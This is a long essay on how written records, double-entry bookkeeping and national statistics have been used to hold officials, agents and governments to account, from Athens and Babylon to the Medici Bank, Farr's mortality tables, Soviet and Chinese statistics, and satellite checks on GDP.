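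The ban gave new power to whoever wrote the texts. In a speech by Lysias from about 399 BC, a prosecutor accuses Nicomachus, a clerk who had worked on the revision, of stretching a four-month job to six years, taking money to add some laws and delete others, and giving opposing litigants contradictory laws. The prosecutor also alleges that Nicomachus failed to submit accounts for his work. The speech is hostile and the verdict is unknown, but the accusation would have made little sense if jurors had thought the written laws were safe from tampering.

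No one audited the jurors either. They voted in secret and gave no reasons. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, an old man addicted to jury service boasts that jurors, unlike every official, answer to nobody. Joyce (2020), in *Lawless Populism or Legal Principle?*, notes that many modern scholars have seen popular rule and legal principle as opposites in ancient Greece. The audit of officials involved both, since written law gave an accuser his grounds and a large jury of citizens decided whether to apply it.

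### Hammurabi's laws

About 1,100 years before the Dreros law, King Hammurabi of Babylon had nearly 300 rules inscribed on a stone pillar more than two metres high. One rule looks like a strong check on officials, since a judge who altered a verdict after sealing it had to pay twelve times the amount at stake and could never sit as a judge again. In the epilogue, the king invites any wronged man to have the pillar read to him so that he can understand his case.

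Written law probably did little to make officials answerable. Babylonian scribes left many records of lawsuits, but surviving judgments seldom if ever cite Hammurabi's laws. According to *The laws of Crete*, most specialists now regard the collection as an academic work that illustrated the king's justice, not meant for use in court. Gagarin considers this an oversimplification, but argues that at least one purpose was to portray Hammurabi as a just king. The Gortyn Code, by contrast, has a one-word introduction ("gods"), names no lawgiver and contains many rules of procedure. Hammurabi's letters are better evidence than his laws that he supervised his officials. In one, he orders a governor to investigate a report of bribery and send the offenders to him.

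### Writs and rolls in medieval England

English kings held their officials to account mainly through correspondence. A writ was a short letter under the royal seal, often giving orders to a sheriff, the king's chief official in a county. According to the website Medieval Writing, sheriffs had to return some writs to a royal justice to prove they had received and acted on them. If one of these writs did not come back, it was a sign that something had gone wrong.

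Other officials recorded what a sheriff owed. In a 1221 case in *Judicial Records (1220-83)*, the court sentenced a man named Thomas to hang for killing Robert Wood. The clerk noted that Thomas's goods were worth 34s. 6d., "for which the sheriff is answerable", so the sheriff could not easily claim later that they had fetched less. Dryburgh's *Originalia Rolls* describes a similar check on money that people had promised the king in return for favours. Clerks in the Chancery, the royal writing office, listed these promises on a roll and sent extracts to the Exchequer several times a year, marking on the roll where the next extract should begin. The Exchequer could thus learn what was due without relying on the sheriff, and use its tallies to see what he had paid.

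From about 1200 the Chancery also copied many of the letters and charters it issued onto rolls. Modern editions for the years to 1307 fill some 46 volumes, according to *The English Royal Chancery in the Thirteenth Century* (2023). The rolls understate how much the clerks wrote, because they never copied the routine writs that began lawsuits. Clanchy instead estimated the Chancery's output from the wax it used for seals, which rose from a little over 3 pounds a week in the late 1220s to more than 30 pounds by the late 1260s. Wax is a good measure of how many letters went out, but not of how many sheriffs obeyed them. Many of the letters also served people who were suing one another.

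Documents spread well beyond the government. In *From Memory to Written Record*, Clanchy estimates that scribes may have written eight million charters for smallholders and serfs in the thirteenth century. People had been slow to trust documents. During a dispute at Canterbury in 1102, one side argued that the word of three bishops outweighed the pope's letters, which it called only "sheepskins blackened with ink".

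They had some reason for suspicion, since monks often forged charters. Clanchy thinks many forgers believed they were putting a donor's real wishes into a form that a court would accept. The *quo warranto* prosecutions demanded specific charters, which made forgery more tempting. The Earl Warenne is supposed to have answered the king's lawyers by holding up a rusty sword his ancestor had carried at the Conquest. The abbot of Chertsey produced a forged charter instead, and it worked. An official copy on a Chancery roll made such a fraud easier to expose, but only for grants made after the rolls began.

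All this made sheriffs answerable to the king but did little for the people they taxed. In 1274 Edward sent commissioners round the country to question local juries under oath about how sheriffs treated people. Their clerks wrote down thousands of complaints of extortion and wrongful arrest, few of which the government could have found in its own rolls.

### What else was needed

Sparta had a form of audit with little or no written law. Plutarch claimed that Lycurgus, its legendary lawgiver, had forbidden anyone to write his laws down (Lane 2025). Spartans learned the rules through their upbringing. According to Aristotle's *Politics*, five annually elected overseers, the ephors, could call every other official to account. Aristotle complained that the ephors decided important cases by their own judgment when they should have followed written rules. Officials could therefore be answerable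 without written law, but they had less protection from the people who judged them.

Cretan cities had been carving laws in stone for some three centuries when Aristotle wrote, but their officials could still avoid being held to account. Former kosmoi, the chief magistrates, became elders for life, faced no audit and did not have to follow written rules. Aristotle says the citizen assembly could only confirm what the elders and kosmoi had decided. An Athenian could accuse an official before a court of several hundred citizens, who had the power to ruin him. In Crete, Aristotle reports, powerful men who did not want to stand trial often had the office of kosmos suspended.

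## Did double-entry bookkeeping let owners supervise distant agents?

A merchant's agent abroad was as hard to watch as a sheriff or a kosmos. By the early fifteenth century, many Venetian merchants no longer travelled with their goods. A merchant might stay at home while an agent sold his cloth in Constantinople, and wait a month or more for each letter.

An owner could keep track of his agent in a ledger, a book divided into separate accounts for people, goods and voyages. Venetian merchants used double entry, recording each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. Roughly speaking, a bookkeeper debits the account that receives something of value and credits the account it comes from. The accountant at Umma had debited and credited a foreman more than three thousand years earlier, but he entered only some of the labour in a second account.

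### One shipment of cloth

Suppose a merchant owns cloth worth 1,000 ducats and nothing else. He debits his cloth account with 1,000 and credits his capital account, which records his own stake in the business. He then ships the cloth to an agent, who writes months later that he has sold it for 1,300 ducats, has paid 50 in customs and storage, and is sending 1,000 home. The merchant's book now contains five pairs of entries.

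| Event | Debit | Credit | Ducats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant starts with cloth | Cloth | Capital | 1,000 |
| Merchant ships the cloth | Voyage | Cloth | 1,000 |
| Agent reports the sale | Agent | Voyage | 1,300 |
| Agent reports his costs | Voyage | Agent | 50 |
| Agent's money arrives | Cash | Agent | 1,000 |

To check his work, the merchant takes a trial balance. He adds up the debits and credits in every account and sees whether the two totals agree.

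| Account | Debits | Credits | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Voyage | 1,050 | 1,300 | 250 credit |
| Agent | 1,300 | 1,050 | 250 debit |
| Cash | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 debit |
| Capital | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 credit |
| **Total** | **4,350** | **4,350** | **1,250 on each side** |

The voyage account has 250 ducats more on the credit side, which is the profit. The agent's account has 250 more on the debit side, which is what he still owes. When the merchant closes the voyage account, he moves the profit to his capital account. His capital rises to 1,250 ducats, which matches the 1,000 he has in cash and the 250 he can claim from the agent.

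Now suppose the agent sold the cloth for 1,300 ducats but writes that he got 1,200. The merchant debits the agent and credits the voyage with 1,200. The profit falls to 150 and so does the agent's debt. Each column adds up to 4,250, so the books balance even though the agent has pocketed 100 ducats.

Every complete entry adds the same amount to the debit and credit columns, so if the columns were equal before, they stay equal whatever the amount. A trial balance can therefore show some of the bookkeeper's slips, but not whether the agent's letter was true.

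| Mistake or deceit | Gap between the columns |
|---|---|
| Merchant debits the agent for the sale but forgets to credit the voyage | 1,300 |
| He debits the agent with 1,300 but credits the voyage with 1,030 | 270 |
| He debits the agent for the money sent home, instead of crediting him | 2,000 |
| He leaves out the money sent home altogether | None |
| He enters the agent's costs twice | None |
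| He charges the sale to a different agent | None |
| He makes two slips that cancel out | None |
| The agent lies about the price | None |

The size of a gap can help the merchant find the slip. The gap of 270 in the second row is a multiple of nine, as the gap always is when someone swaps two neighbouring digits. The merchant has to look outside the ledger to find mistakes that leave no gap. If he forgot to enter the agent's 1,000 ducats, he would have more coins in his chest than in his cash account. But counting coins in Venice would not reveal what a buyer had paid in Constantinople.

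An honest estimate can be as inaccurate as a deliberately false entry. Luca Pacioli, the friar and mathematician who published the first printed description of the method in 1494, discussed a merchant who exchanges wool for pepper and has to estimate the pepper's value before he can enter it. Toms (2016), in *Double entry and the rise of capitalism*, points out that the debits and credits will agree whether or not the estimate is accurate.

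### Bankers at the Bologna fair

Merchants probably learned double entry from bankers, who used it for their own reasons. The earliest known example is part of a ledger that Florentine bankers kept at a fair in Bologna in May 1211. Four pages survive, with more than 160 entries in 44 accounts.

Historians have disagreed about whether this is double entry, partly because many expected a system that ended in a profit figure and a balance sheet. In *The emergence of double entry bookkeeping*, Sangster uses a simpler test based on the work of Frederic C. Lane, an economic historian of Venice. Sangster looks for an equal debit and credit in two accounts, with each entry identifying the other account. In one clear case both accounts survive. The credit ends with "posted to debit above", and the matching debit is in the account immediately above it. For nearly all the other entries the second account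 is lost, so Sangster relies on the bankers' wording in the surviving one.

He traces the method to a shortage of good coins. A payment of £8 took at least 1,920 silver pennies, and the person receiving them had to check each one. A banker could spare both parties the trouble by charging the sum to the buyer's account and adding it to the seller's. If the banker wrote it in only one account, he would have no record of the payment for the other customer.

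The bankers also had to think about lawsuits. Fairs brought together strangers from across northern Italy, and a Florentine in Bologna could not count on local opinion to support him in a dispute. Courts gave the most weight to eyewitnesses, then to documents, then to what everybody in the area believed. So the bankers recorded the names of witnesses and guarantors, and the terms of loans. Sangster argues that they designed their entries to serve as evidence, and that merchants' courts came to accept ledgers in this form.

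Much of this is inference, because few rules of these courts survive from before 1211. Sangster reasons backwards from two Florentine ledgers of the 1290s, which have page numbers and a separate column for amounts but otherwise use much the same method. The part of his explanation about transfers between customers accounts for the banker's need for two entries. The courts explain only why he put so much detail in them, since he could have listed witnesses just as well in a single list of loans.

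Once courts accepted ledgers as proof, people changed what they recorded. Judges in fourteenth-century Florence accepted bank ledgers as evidence, and some merchants hurried to add the bank's entries that were missing from their own books, even if they did not know whether those entries were correct. The resulting agreement between the two sets of books was worthless as a check. A ledger could also incriminate its owner. The bankers of 1211 openly recorded several loans at 20 per cent interest and one at 30. A church council of 1311–12 named account books as evidence of usury, and Sangster suggests that bankers may have stopped recording interest only after that.

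A Genoese law of 1327 required accounts to follow "the method of the bankers", and a government ledger of 1340 is in double entry.

### Did merchants use it to calculate profit?

The German economist Werner Sombart thought double-entry bookkeeping came from the same spirit as the science of Galileo and Newton, because it reduced everything in a business to quantities. The sociologist Max Weber defined a rational capitalist firm as one that works out its income by striking a balance. In *Did double-entry bookkeeping contribute to economic development, specifically the introduction of capitalism?*, Ryan (2014) quotes the historian Frederick Nussbaum, who similarly thought that bookkeeping made the idea of capital possible by turning gain into a definite sum of money. If they were right, an owner could have judged every agent and voyage by what each earned on his capital.

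The economist Basil Yamey spent decades checking such claims against textbooks and surviving account books. He reasoned that merchants who used profit figures to make decisions would have balanced their books regularly, but he found that many merchants did not. In 1651 the textbook writer Richard Dafforne listed only three occasions for balancing: when the books were full, when the merchant stopped trading, and when he died.

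Yamey also examined seven sets of double-entry accounts from between 1655 and 1774, six kept by individuals and one by a partnership. Three of the owners balanced their books every year, three did so irregularly, and one never did in eleven years. Four of the seven sets left out some assets or debts, and three sets did not balance. Yamey concluded that merchants valued double entry mainly for keeping their affairs in order, and that simpler books could have given them much the same information for business decisions.

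The seven were accounts that he came across and could easily get hold of, not chosen as a fair sample, and all of them date from at least two centuries after the Venetian merchants whom Lane studied. But later work has tended to support him about profit. Hoskin and Macve (1986), in *Accounting and the Examination*, agree that businesses used double entry only sporadically until the nineteenth century. Toms finds no evidence that anyone calculated a firm's total profit as a share of its total capital much before 1800, or perhaps even 1850. He suggests that accounting changed in response to economic development rather than causing it.

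The sociologists Bruce Carruthers and Wendy Espeland offered another explanation in 1991. They argued that double entry was partly rhetoric, which merchants used to persuade others that their business was honest and rational. Pacioli, for example, told merchants to mark their first books with a cross and begin them in the name of God. Yamey (2005), in *The historical significance of double-entry bookkeeping*, considered this kind of claim along with more exotic ones, such as a link between double entry and Manichaeism, an ancient religion about the conflict between light and darkness. Balanced books would have helped merchants persuade people because they look like proof of care. They are much weaker proof of honesty, because the books in the cloth example still balance after the agent has lied.

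### Could a merchant manage agents from his desk?

Yamey thought merchants could do without elaborate calculations because most were involved closely enough in their own affairs to know how they were doing. That reasoning fits a shopkeeper better than a Venetian whose cloth was in Constantinople. Lane, who had studied the books of the Venetian merchant Andrea Barbarigo, argued that double entry helped merchants like Barbarigo stay at home and control their agents, but Yamey rejected the idea.

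The irregular balancing that Yamey found does not settle this dispute. In the cloth example, the merchant can see at any time that his agent owes him 250 ducats by looking at the agent's account. He doesn't need to balance the rest of the ledger or work out his profit for the year.

Lane's case rests largely on Venetians all keeping accounts in the same way. In a passage that Sangster and Santini (2022) quote in *Lost in translation*, he wrote that each merchant knew "what ought to be in the other's books" about a deal between them. If the agent kept proper accounts, his ledger should have included 1,300 ducats received for the merchant, 50 spent and 1,000 sent. The merchant could ask for a copy and compare it with his own ledger. At least some agents kept such books. A ledger survives from Giacomo Badoer, who traded in Constantinople from 1436 to 1439, partly as an agent for other merchants.

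Each entry in a Venetian ledger also named the account that held its matching entry, which made it hard to remove anything without leaving a trace. Kuter, Sangster and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Accounting History*, entered the contents of a damaged mid-fifteenth-century ledger in a database and used these cross-references to reconstruct missing entries, including those of some accounts that had disappeared entirely. A merchant who suspected his bookkeeper of tearing out a page could have reconstructed its entries the same way by hand, though more slowly.

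An agent who lied about the price of cloth did so before anyone in Venice recorded the sale. If he reported a false price of 1,200 ducats, he could enter the same figure in his own ledger, and his books would agree with the merchant's. The buyer's ledger would show the true price, but the merchant might never see it. More realistically, the merchant might hear from someone else what cloth had been selling for.

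Venice was a good place to check what agents reported. According to Sangster and Santini, wholesale merchants met at the Rialto, the city's main market, to trade and hear news, and they feared losing the right to trade there. Venetians also tended to open a separate account for each shipment, so a merchant with two agents in the same city could compare the prices they reported for similar cloth. The ledger helped him notice a suspicious figure, but he needed gossip, letters or a second agent to learn that it was false.

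A simpler record might have helped the owner almost as much. If he had kept only a page for the agent, with 1,300 on one side and 50 and 1,000 on the other, he would still have known that the agent owed him 250. Double entry linked that page to the voyage account, so he could see how the agent's costs affected the profit, and gave him a way to catch his own errors. Much of Yamey's point still seems right to me, even if he was wrong to dismiss Lane.

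Recent support for Lane's side of the argument comes from *Sedentary Merchants, Agents, and Double Entry Accounting* (Picciaia, Mari and Sangster, 2026), which presents new evidence from a study of a bookkeeping manual that Alvise Casanova published in 1558. Picciaia, Mari and Sangster accept that merchants before 1800 rarely calculated profit and never did so accurately, but argue that double entry was crucial to them for other reasons. According to *Bookkeeping Textbooks*, Casanova had held government posts and does not seem to have been a schoolmaster, and his printer may have hoped to sell the long sample accounts to readers outside Venice. The manual is good evidence of what Casanova thought merchants should do, but letters in which an owner challenged an agent over a particular entry would be better evidence of what merchants did.

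Some of the larger claims for double entry are harder to accept. Sangster and Santini argue that Venetian trade could never have flourished as it did without double entry, and note that every surviving ledger from the city's medieval wholesale merchants uses it. We therefore can't compare these merchants with Venetians who did without it. Sangster (2025), in *The Diffusion of Double Entry Bookkeeping before 1800*, argues that Italian bankers carried the method across Europe because it made credit easier to use. Yet the German merchants of the Hanseatic League ran a large trade across the Baltic and the North Sea for centuries before they adopted it, often relying on relatives and partners abroad.

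### The Medici Bank

The Medici Bank of Florence (1397–1494) is a harder test of what accounts could do, because its owners required regular balance sheets. Tuscan partnerships generally lasted only a few years, so the partners had to calculate profits to divide them. The economic historian Raymond de Roover reconstructed the bank's methods from its surviving records in a 1963 history.

The Medici set up each foreign branch as a separate partnership, with the local manager as a junior partner. Angelo Tani, who ran the Bruges branch under a contract of 1455, put up a sixth of the capital and received a fifth of the profits. The contract restricted whom he could lend to. Every year he had to close his books and send a balance sheet to Florence, where the general manager checked it for doubtful or overdue debts. He could do this because the branches listed each customer's debt separately.

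This was a much stronger check than a trial balance, but it did not prevent ruinous loans to princes. Tani's successor in Bruges, Tommaso Portinari, lent heavily to Charles the Bold, Duke of Burgundy. By de Roover's figures, a later contract limited these loans to 6,000 Flemish pounds, and Charles owed about 9,500 when he died in 1477. The London branch had similar trouble with Edward IV of England. The Medici gave up both branches within a few years.

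Bad loans can stay on a balance sheet for a long time. Suppose a branch lends 1,000 ducats to a duke who will never repay more than 400. A careful manager would credit the duke's account with 600 and debit the same amount as a loss. If the manager doesn't record the loss, the books still balance, and the branch appears 600 ducats richer than it is. Since he shares in the profits, he has a reason to leave the loss out. De Roover found that Lionetto de' Rossi, who managed the Medici bank's Lyons branch, had reported profits without allowing properly for debts that customers were unlikely to pay. The Medici called him back to Florence in 1485 and had him jailed.

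De Roover put much of the blame on headquarters. Francesco Sassetti, the general manager, was too lenient with the branches, and Lorenzo de' Medici took little interest in the business and had political reasons to keep princes happy. The balance sheets listed the debtors for headquarters to ask about, but someone still had to question the branch manager and overrule him if he insisted that a duke would pay. When the London branch got into difficulty in the 1460s, the bank sent Tani there to sort it out.

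### Accounts for shareholders and regulators

The Medici owned few enough businesses to question each manager. By the middle of the nineteenth century, a large railway company might have thousands of shareholders. Most would never meet its managers or open its books, so they depended on the accounts the directors published. Yamey thought double entry only became really useful then.

A British law of 1844 required many companies to present a balance sheet to their shareholders and appoint auditors. Parliament made both optional for most of them in 1856, and did not make audits compulsory again for companies in general until 1900. Even when companies published accounts, their directors had considerable freedom in how to prepare them.

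Railways could adjust their reported profits especially easily. If a company spent £100,000 on its track, it could record the money as a running cost, which cut that year's profit by £100,000, or as an investment, which left the profit unchanged. Its books would balance either way. In the 1840s George Hudson, who controlled several British lines, paid shareholders dividends that the railways had not earned. Committees of shareholders exposed him in 1849, after gaining access to the companies' books.

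American railways had meanwhile begun to use accounts to supervise their own staff. Hoskin and Macve suggest that the railways were the first businesses to build modern systems of accountability, in which managers used written reports to judge people throughout an organisation. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railways, had a harder time supervising them from outside. It collected annual reports from the companies from 1887, but had little power to make them keep comparable books.

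In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission prescribe how railways kept their accounts and send examiners to inspect the books at any time. Anyone who knowingly made a false entry could go to prison for up to three years. If every company classified repairs in the same way, the commission could compare their costs and better judge whether a railway's charges were reasonable.

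Common rules did not remove the need for judgment. The commission soon required railways to record an expense each year for the wear on their locomotives and carriages, but they had to estimate how long these would last. Accounts prepared under detailed rules can still mislead investors, as Lehman Brothers' did before the bank collapsed in 2008.

The act also made it illegal for railways to keep any accounts the commission had not approved. This helped with an old abuse, in which a railway charged a favoured customer the published rate and then secretly refunded part of it. The railway could no longer lawfully record such refunds in private books, and an examiner who suspected a refund could compare the railway's entries with the customer's freight bills.

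## Did statistical bureaus let governments and citizens see what was going wrong?

A statistical bureau collects and publishes figures about a whole country, which lets people compare towns much as uniform accounts let a regulator compare railways. In 1836 Parliament created one for England and Wales, the General Register Office, to record births, marriages and deaths.

Local registrars recorded each death with the person's age and the cause, and sent copies to London every three months. Anyone who buried a body without a registrar's certificate had to notify the registrar or risk a fine of up to £10, so few deaths went unrecorded. William Farr, a doctor, worked on these records from 1839. He complained that doctors used several names for one disease and one name for several diseases, which he compared to a lack of standard weights and measures. The London office sent doctors a list of causes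 of death to choose from.

Clerks then sorted the deaths by place, age and cause, and Farr divided the totals by the census population to get rates. The office published results weekly for London and yearly for the whole country. Farr's *Letter to the Registrar-General* introduced more than 400 pages of tables comparing the "salubrity" of every part of England and Wales in 1851–60.

### From deaths to a death rate

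Under the *Public Health Act 1848* (reproduced in the Irish Statute Book), the General Board of Health in London could send an inspector to hold a public inquiry into a place's sewers, water and burial grounds if deaths there had averaged more than 23 per 1,000 people a year over at least seven years. A town of 20,000 people that averaged 500 deaths a year over that period would have exceeded the threshold, with a rate of 25 per 1,000.

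Requiring seven years of figures made it easier to distinguish a high death rate from bad luck. At exactly 23 deaths per 1,000 people, the town would average 460 deaths a year. Chance alone would often move that number up or down by about 21 (the square root of 460), so 500 deaths in one year might just be bad luck. Over seven years, the expected total would be 3,220, with a typical variation of about 57. A total of 3,500 would be very hard to attribute to chance, although epidemics make the real variation larger than this calculation suggests.

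The act allowed the board to send an inspector "if and when they shall think fit", but did not oblige it to. Residents could request one if a tenth of local poor-rate payers signed a petition. At Haworth in Yorkshire, the curate Patrick Brontë helped to organise such a petition in 1849. The inspector found that about two in five of those who died there were under six. Some property owners opposed the cost of improvements, and Haworth waited several more years for a reservoir.

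### When a death rate misleads

The Medical Officer of Health for Hackney, a district of London, warned readers of one report not to assume that the districts with the highest death rates were the unhealthiest, partly because some districts had more infants or older people than others.

| Age | Mill town: people | Deaths | Rate per 1,000 | Seaside town: people | Deaths | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
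| Under 5 | 3,000 | 210 | 70 | 2,000 | 120 | 60 |
| 5 to 59 | 16,000 | 176 | 11 | 14,000 | 140 | 10 |
| 60 and over | 1,000 | 70 | 70 | 4,000 | 240 | 60 |
| **All ages** | **20,000** | **456** | **22.8** | **20,000** | **500** | **25** |

At every age, people are safer in the seaside town than in the mill town, but the seaside town has the higher death rate because so many of its residents are old. Under the 1848 act, the board could have sent an inspector to the seaside town and not to the mill town.

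One solution is to compare people of similar ages. The Medical Officer of Health for the City of London included a table in a report that gave each district's death rate for boys under five beside its general rate. To get a single figure for each town, a statistician can instead work out how many people would die if both towns had the same mix of ages. This is called standardising:

standardised rate = sum over age groups of (share of the standard population × local death rate at that age)

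Suppose the standard population has 130 people under five, 800 aged 5 to 59 and 70 aged 60 or over in every 1,000. The seaside town's rate becomes 130 × 0.06 + 800 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.06, or 20 per 1,000. The mill town's rate is still 22.8. The actuary F.G.P. Neison proposed this kind of correction in 1844, four years before Parliament wrote the uncorrected rate into law.

Standardising a death rate doesn't correct a wrong population figure. A census took place only every ten years, so a fast-growing town could have far more people than the last census had counted, which made its death rate look too high. The City medical officer's table used deaths from 1838 to 1844 and the population from the 1841 census, the middle year, which would keep this error small if growth was steady.

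### A fault that no witness could see

A doctor in a town of 20,000 people with 500 deaths a year could not tell that this number was unusual without knowing how many people died elsewhere. In 1859 Farr picked out 63 "healthy districts". According to *Survey of the mortality in Dr Farr's 63 healthy districts*, these were places where no more than 17 people per 1,000 had died each year from 1849 to 1853. At that rate, the doctor's town would have 340 deaths a year, 160 fewer than it did.

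Farr found healthy districts in nearly every county, which made it harder to blame a town's poor health on its soil or climate. Local officials used his comparison for decades. In 1880 the Medical Officer of Health for Whitechapel, in east London, cited Farr's calculation that nearly half of children in Liverpool died within five years of birth, 284,960 more per million births than in the healthy districts.

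The comparison was somewhat unfair to Liverpool, because the healthy districts were mostly places where industry had not grown, and they differed from a crowded port in wealth and work as well as drains. Death rates could show where people were dying too often, but they were less useful for explaining why. After the cholera epidemic of 1849, Farr found that London's death rates fell steadily with height above the Thames, and took this as evidence that bad air spread the disease. The physician John Snow thought the cause was dirty water, which was also more common in low-lying districts. In the next epidemic, Snow used the office's lists of deaths to go from house to house and find out which company supplied the water.

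By 1866 Farr had largely accepted Snow's view. That summer he saw from the weekly returns that most of London's cholera deaths were in the area served by the East London Water Company. Its engineer told *The Times* that the company had not supplied a drop of unfiltered water. Two customers then reported finding eels in their pipes, and a government inspector concluded that unfiltered water had got through. Farr could identify the company as a suspect from the death returns, but proving that it had supplied unfiltered water required other evidence.

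### Who decides what to count?

The preface to *Vital Statistics*, a textbook for medical officers, quotes a Dr Guy on why numbers are preferable to words. He complained that "the sometimes of the cautious is the often of the sanguine", whereas a number means the same to everyone. But people could still disagree about what the number counted.

In his first report, Farr listed 63 deaths from starvation in the second half of 1837. Edwin Chadwick, the secretary of the commission that ran poor relief, objected, because people starving would mean his commission was failing. Farr replied that hunger killed many more than those 63 people, by weakening them until they died of disease. The two men could agree on who had died and still disagree about how many had starved, because a clerk had to put each death under one heading.

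In *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993), the French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières argued that officials cannot count anything until they agree to treat different cases as equivalent. An unemployment count, for example, might group together a docker without a ship to unload, a clerk between jobs and a widow who has given up looking for work, though they may have little in common. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics generally counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, which leaves out the widow.

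Desrosières held that people construct a statistical category, and then laws, forms and budgets make it solid enough for others to rely on. He did not conclude that statistics are fictions. Political opponents also need some shared figures, or they cannot settle anything by checking the evidence. Scott's account of legibility has a different emphasis and is mostly about what officials gain from simplified records.

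In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the American historian Theodore Porter argued that officials often rely on numbers because they are weak. Officials who face suspicious outsiders need a rule that seems to leave them no choice, while those whom everyone trusts can rely on their own judgment. Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. The Corps faced hostile railways, power companies and rival agencies, and over the following decades it replaced loose estimates of benefits with elaborate rules for calculating them.

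The General Board of Health fits Porter's argument quite well. It had a small staff and many enemies who resented interference from London, so being able to point to a number in an act of Parliament helped it. But a rule can protect an official from a charge of favouritism and still be a bad rule, as it would have been for the seaside town. Porter's engineers also had some freedom to decide which benefits to count, and therefore which dams would pass.

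### The Soviet census and the Chinese harvest

A government that controls its statistical bureau can keep an accurate figure from everyone else. On the night of 6 January 1937, Soviet census-takers counted about 162 million people. Stalin had claimed 168 million for the end of 1933, and official plans assumed around 180 million by the end of 1937. Much of the gap came from the famine of 1932–33, which the government denied and which killed at least five million people. More than half of adults also told the census-takers they were religious, despite years of official campaigns against religion.

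In September 1937, the Soviet government annulled that year's census, claiming that the statisticians had broken the basic rules of their science. It arrested the officials in charge and had several of them shot. A new census in 1939 reported 170.6 million people, which historians believe officials had inflated. The leadership had learned from the 1937 census roughly how many people were missing, but Soviet citizens could not use it, and researchers did not publish its results until around 1990.

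In China, the false figures misled the government too. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, local officials competed to report record harvests. One county claimed 65 tonnes of rice from a plot of about a fifteenth of a hectare. Party committees had taken control of local statistical offices, so few people could object. Late in 1958 the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. It cut the figure to 250 million the following year and later to 200 million.

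Inflated harvest reports in China did direct harm because the state based the amount of grain it took partly on them. Suppose a commune harvests 1,000 tonnes and reports 2,000, and the state takes 30 per cent of the reported figure. It collects 600 tonnes and leaves 400, when an honest report would have left 700. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state took around 67 million, or nearly 40 per cent, up from about a quarter in 1957. Estimates of deaths in the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million.

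Adding up returns from thousands of communes did not cancel out the errors, because nearly all of them were overstatements. An independent sample of fields, with the crop cut and weighed by people who did not answer to the local party secretary, would have exposed the exaggeration. China's leaders did receive warnings. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, questioned the harvest claims in 1959, and Mao dismissed him.

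### Checking growth figures from space

Governments still have reasons to exaggerate, especially about economic growth. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, and most governments calculate their own. But governments cannot alter what satellites record, and countries generally get brighter at night as they get richer. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, therefore tested whether the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies.

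In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), he estimated an equation of this form for each country and year:

ln(GDP) = β × ln(light) + γ × autocracy × ln(light) + δ × autocracy + country effect + year effect

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and β is an elasticity, the percentage change in GDP that goes with a 1 per cent change in light. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as a preference for bright street lighting, and the year effect removes changes that affect every country, such as a new satellite. The key coefficient, γ, is the extra growth that more autocratic governments report for the same change in light. Martinez assumes that γ would be zero without manipulation.

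He found that it was well above zero, and concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same name, the estimate uses data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and a government with true growth of 2 per cent would report 2.7. The earlier version, which covered fewer countries and years, estimated the exaggeration at 15 to 30 per cent in the most autocratic regimes. By those estimates, China's economy grew to about two and a half times its 1992 size by 2008, while the official figures showed it more than tripling.

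Martinez found that differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity or the skill of statistical offices did not explain the basic result, which might otherwise have meant only that growth in autocracies produces less light. The exaggeration also seemed greater in years of low growth and before elections. Among poor countries, it appeared only once they had become too rich to qualify for certain grants and cheap loans, and so had less to gain from looking poor.

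His most persuasive evidence comes from the components of GDP. He found exaggeration in investment and government spending, where the figures come largely from the government itself. He found no sign of it in exports or imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which researchers can check with household surveys. A general difference in how autocracies use light would not obviously produce this pattern.

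Other economists have found reasons to distrust the lights. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, compared light with GDP in American and Chinese counties and Indonesian districts. The elasticity changed with the size of the area, the period, the satellite, and whether the area was urban. In the United States, light was falling while GDP kept growing. The satellites pass over at about 1.30 or 3 in the morning, so they miss a restaurant that closes at nine but pick up new street lights. Light is therefore much better at showing which places are rich than which are growing. In another study, Gibson criticised the older satellite images, the kind Martinez used, for blurring and for not distinguishing between very bright places.

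These findings mostly concern small areas and provide little evidence about autocracies, so they do not show that Martinez is wrong. His method allows the elasticity to differ between countries, provided that, without manipulation, it would not vary systematically with how democratic they are. But the more things affect the elasticity, the harder it is to be sure that none of them also differs between democracies and autocracies. In *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018) also used night lights, to decide how much weight to give various Chinese economic indicators. They concluded that China might be growing faster than its government reported.

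Democracies may not be an accurate baseline either. Research led by Chan found signs that democratic governments also overstate growth, and that an overstatement of about 1 per cent is followed by a rise of about 0.5 per cent in voters' support for the government. If so, Martinez measured only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do, and their total exaggeration would be larger. His evidence that autocracies exaggerate is stronger than his evidence of how much they do, which is too weak to correct one country's growth figure for a single year.

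### The dismissal at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025, President Donald Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the main US figures on jobs and consumer prices. That morning the bureau had reported only 73,000 new jobs for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the report but offered no evidence (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

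Revisions are a normal part of the bureau's work. Each month it surveys about 120,000 employers and government agencies, many of which reply late. It publishes an estimate based on the replies it has, then revises that estimate twice as more come in. Once a year it corrects its figures against the tax records that nearly all employers have to file for unemployment insurance. A large revision means the first estimate was poor, but a bureau that wanted to deceive people would have little reason to publish the revision. Former commissioners also pointed out that career staff prepare the figures before the commissioner sees them.

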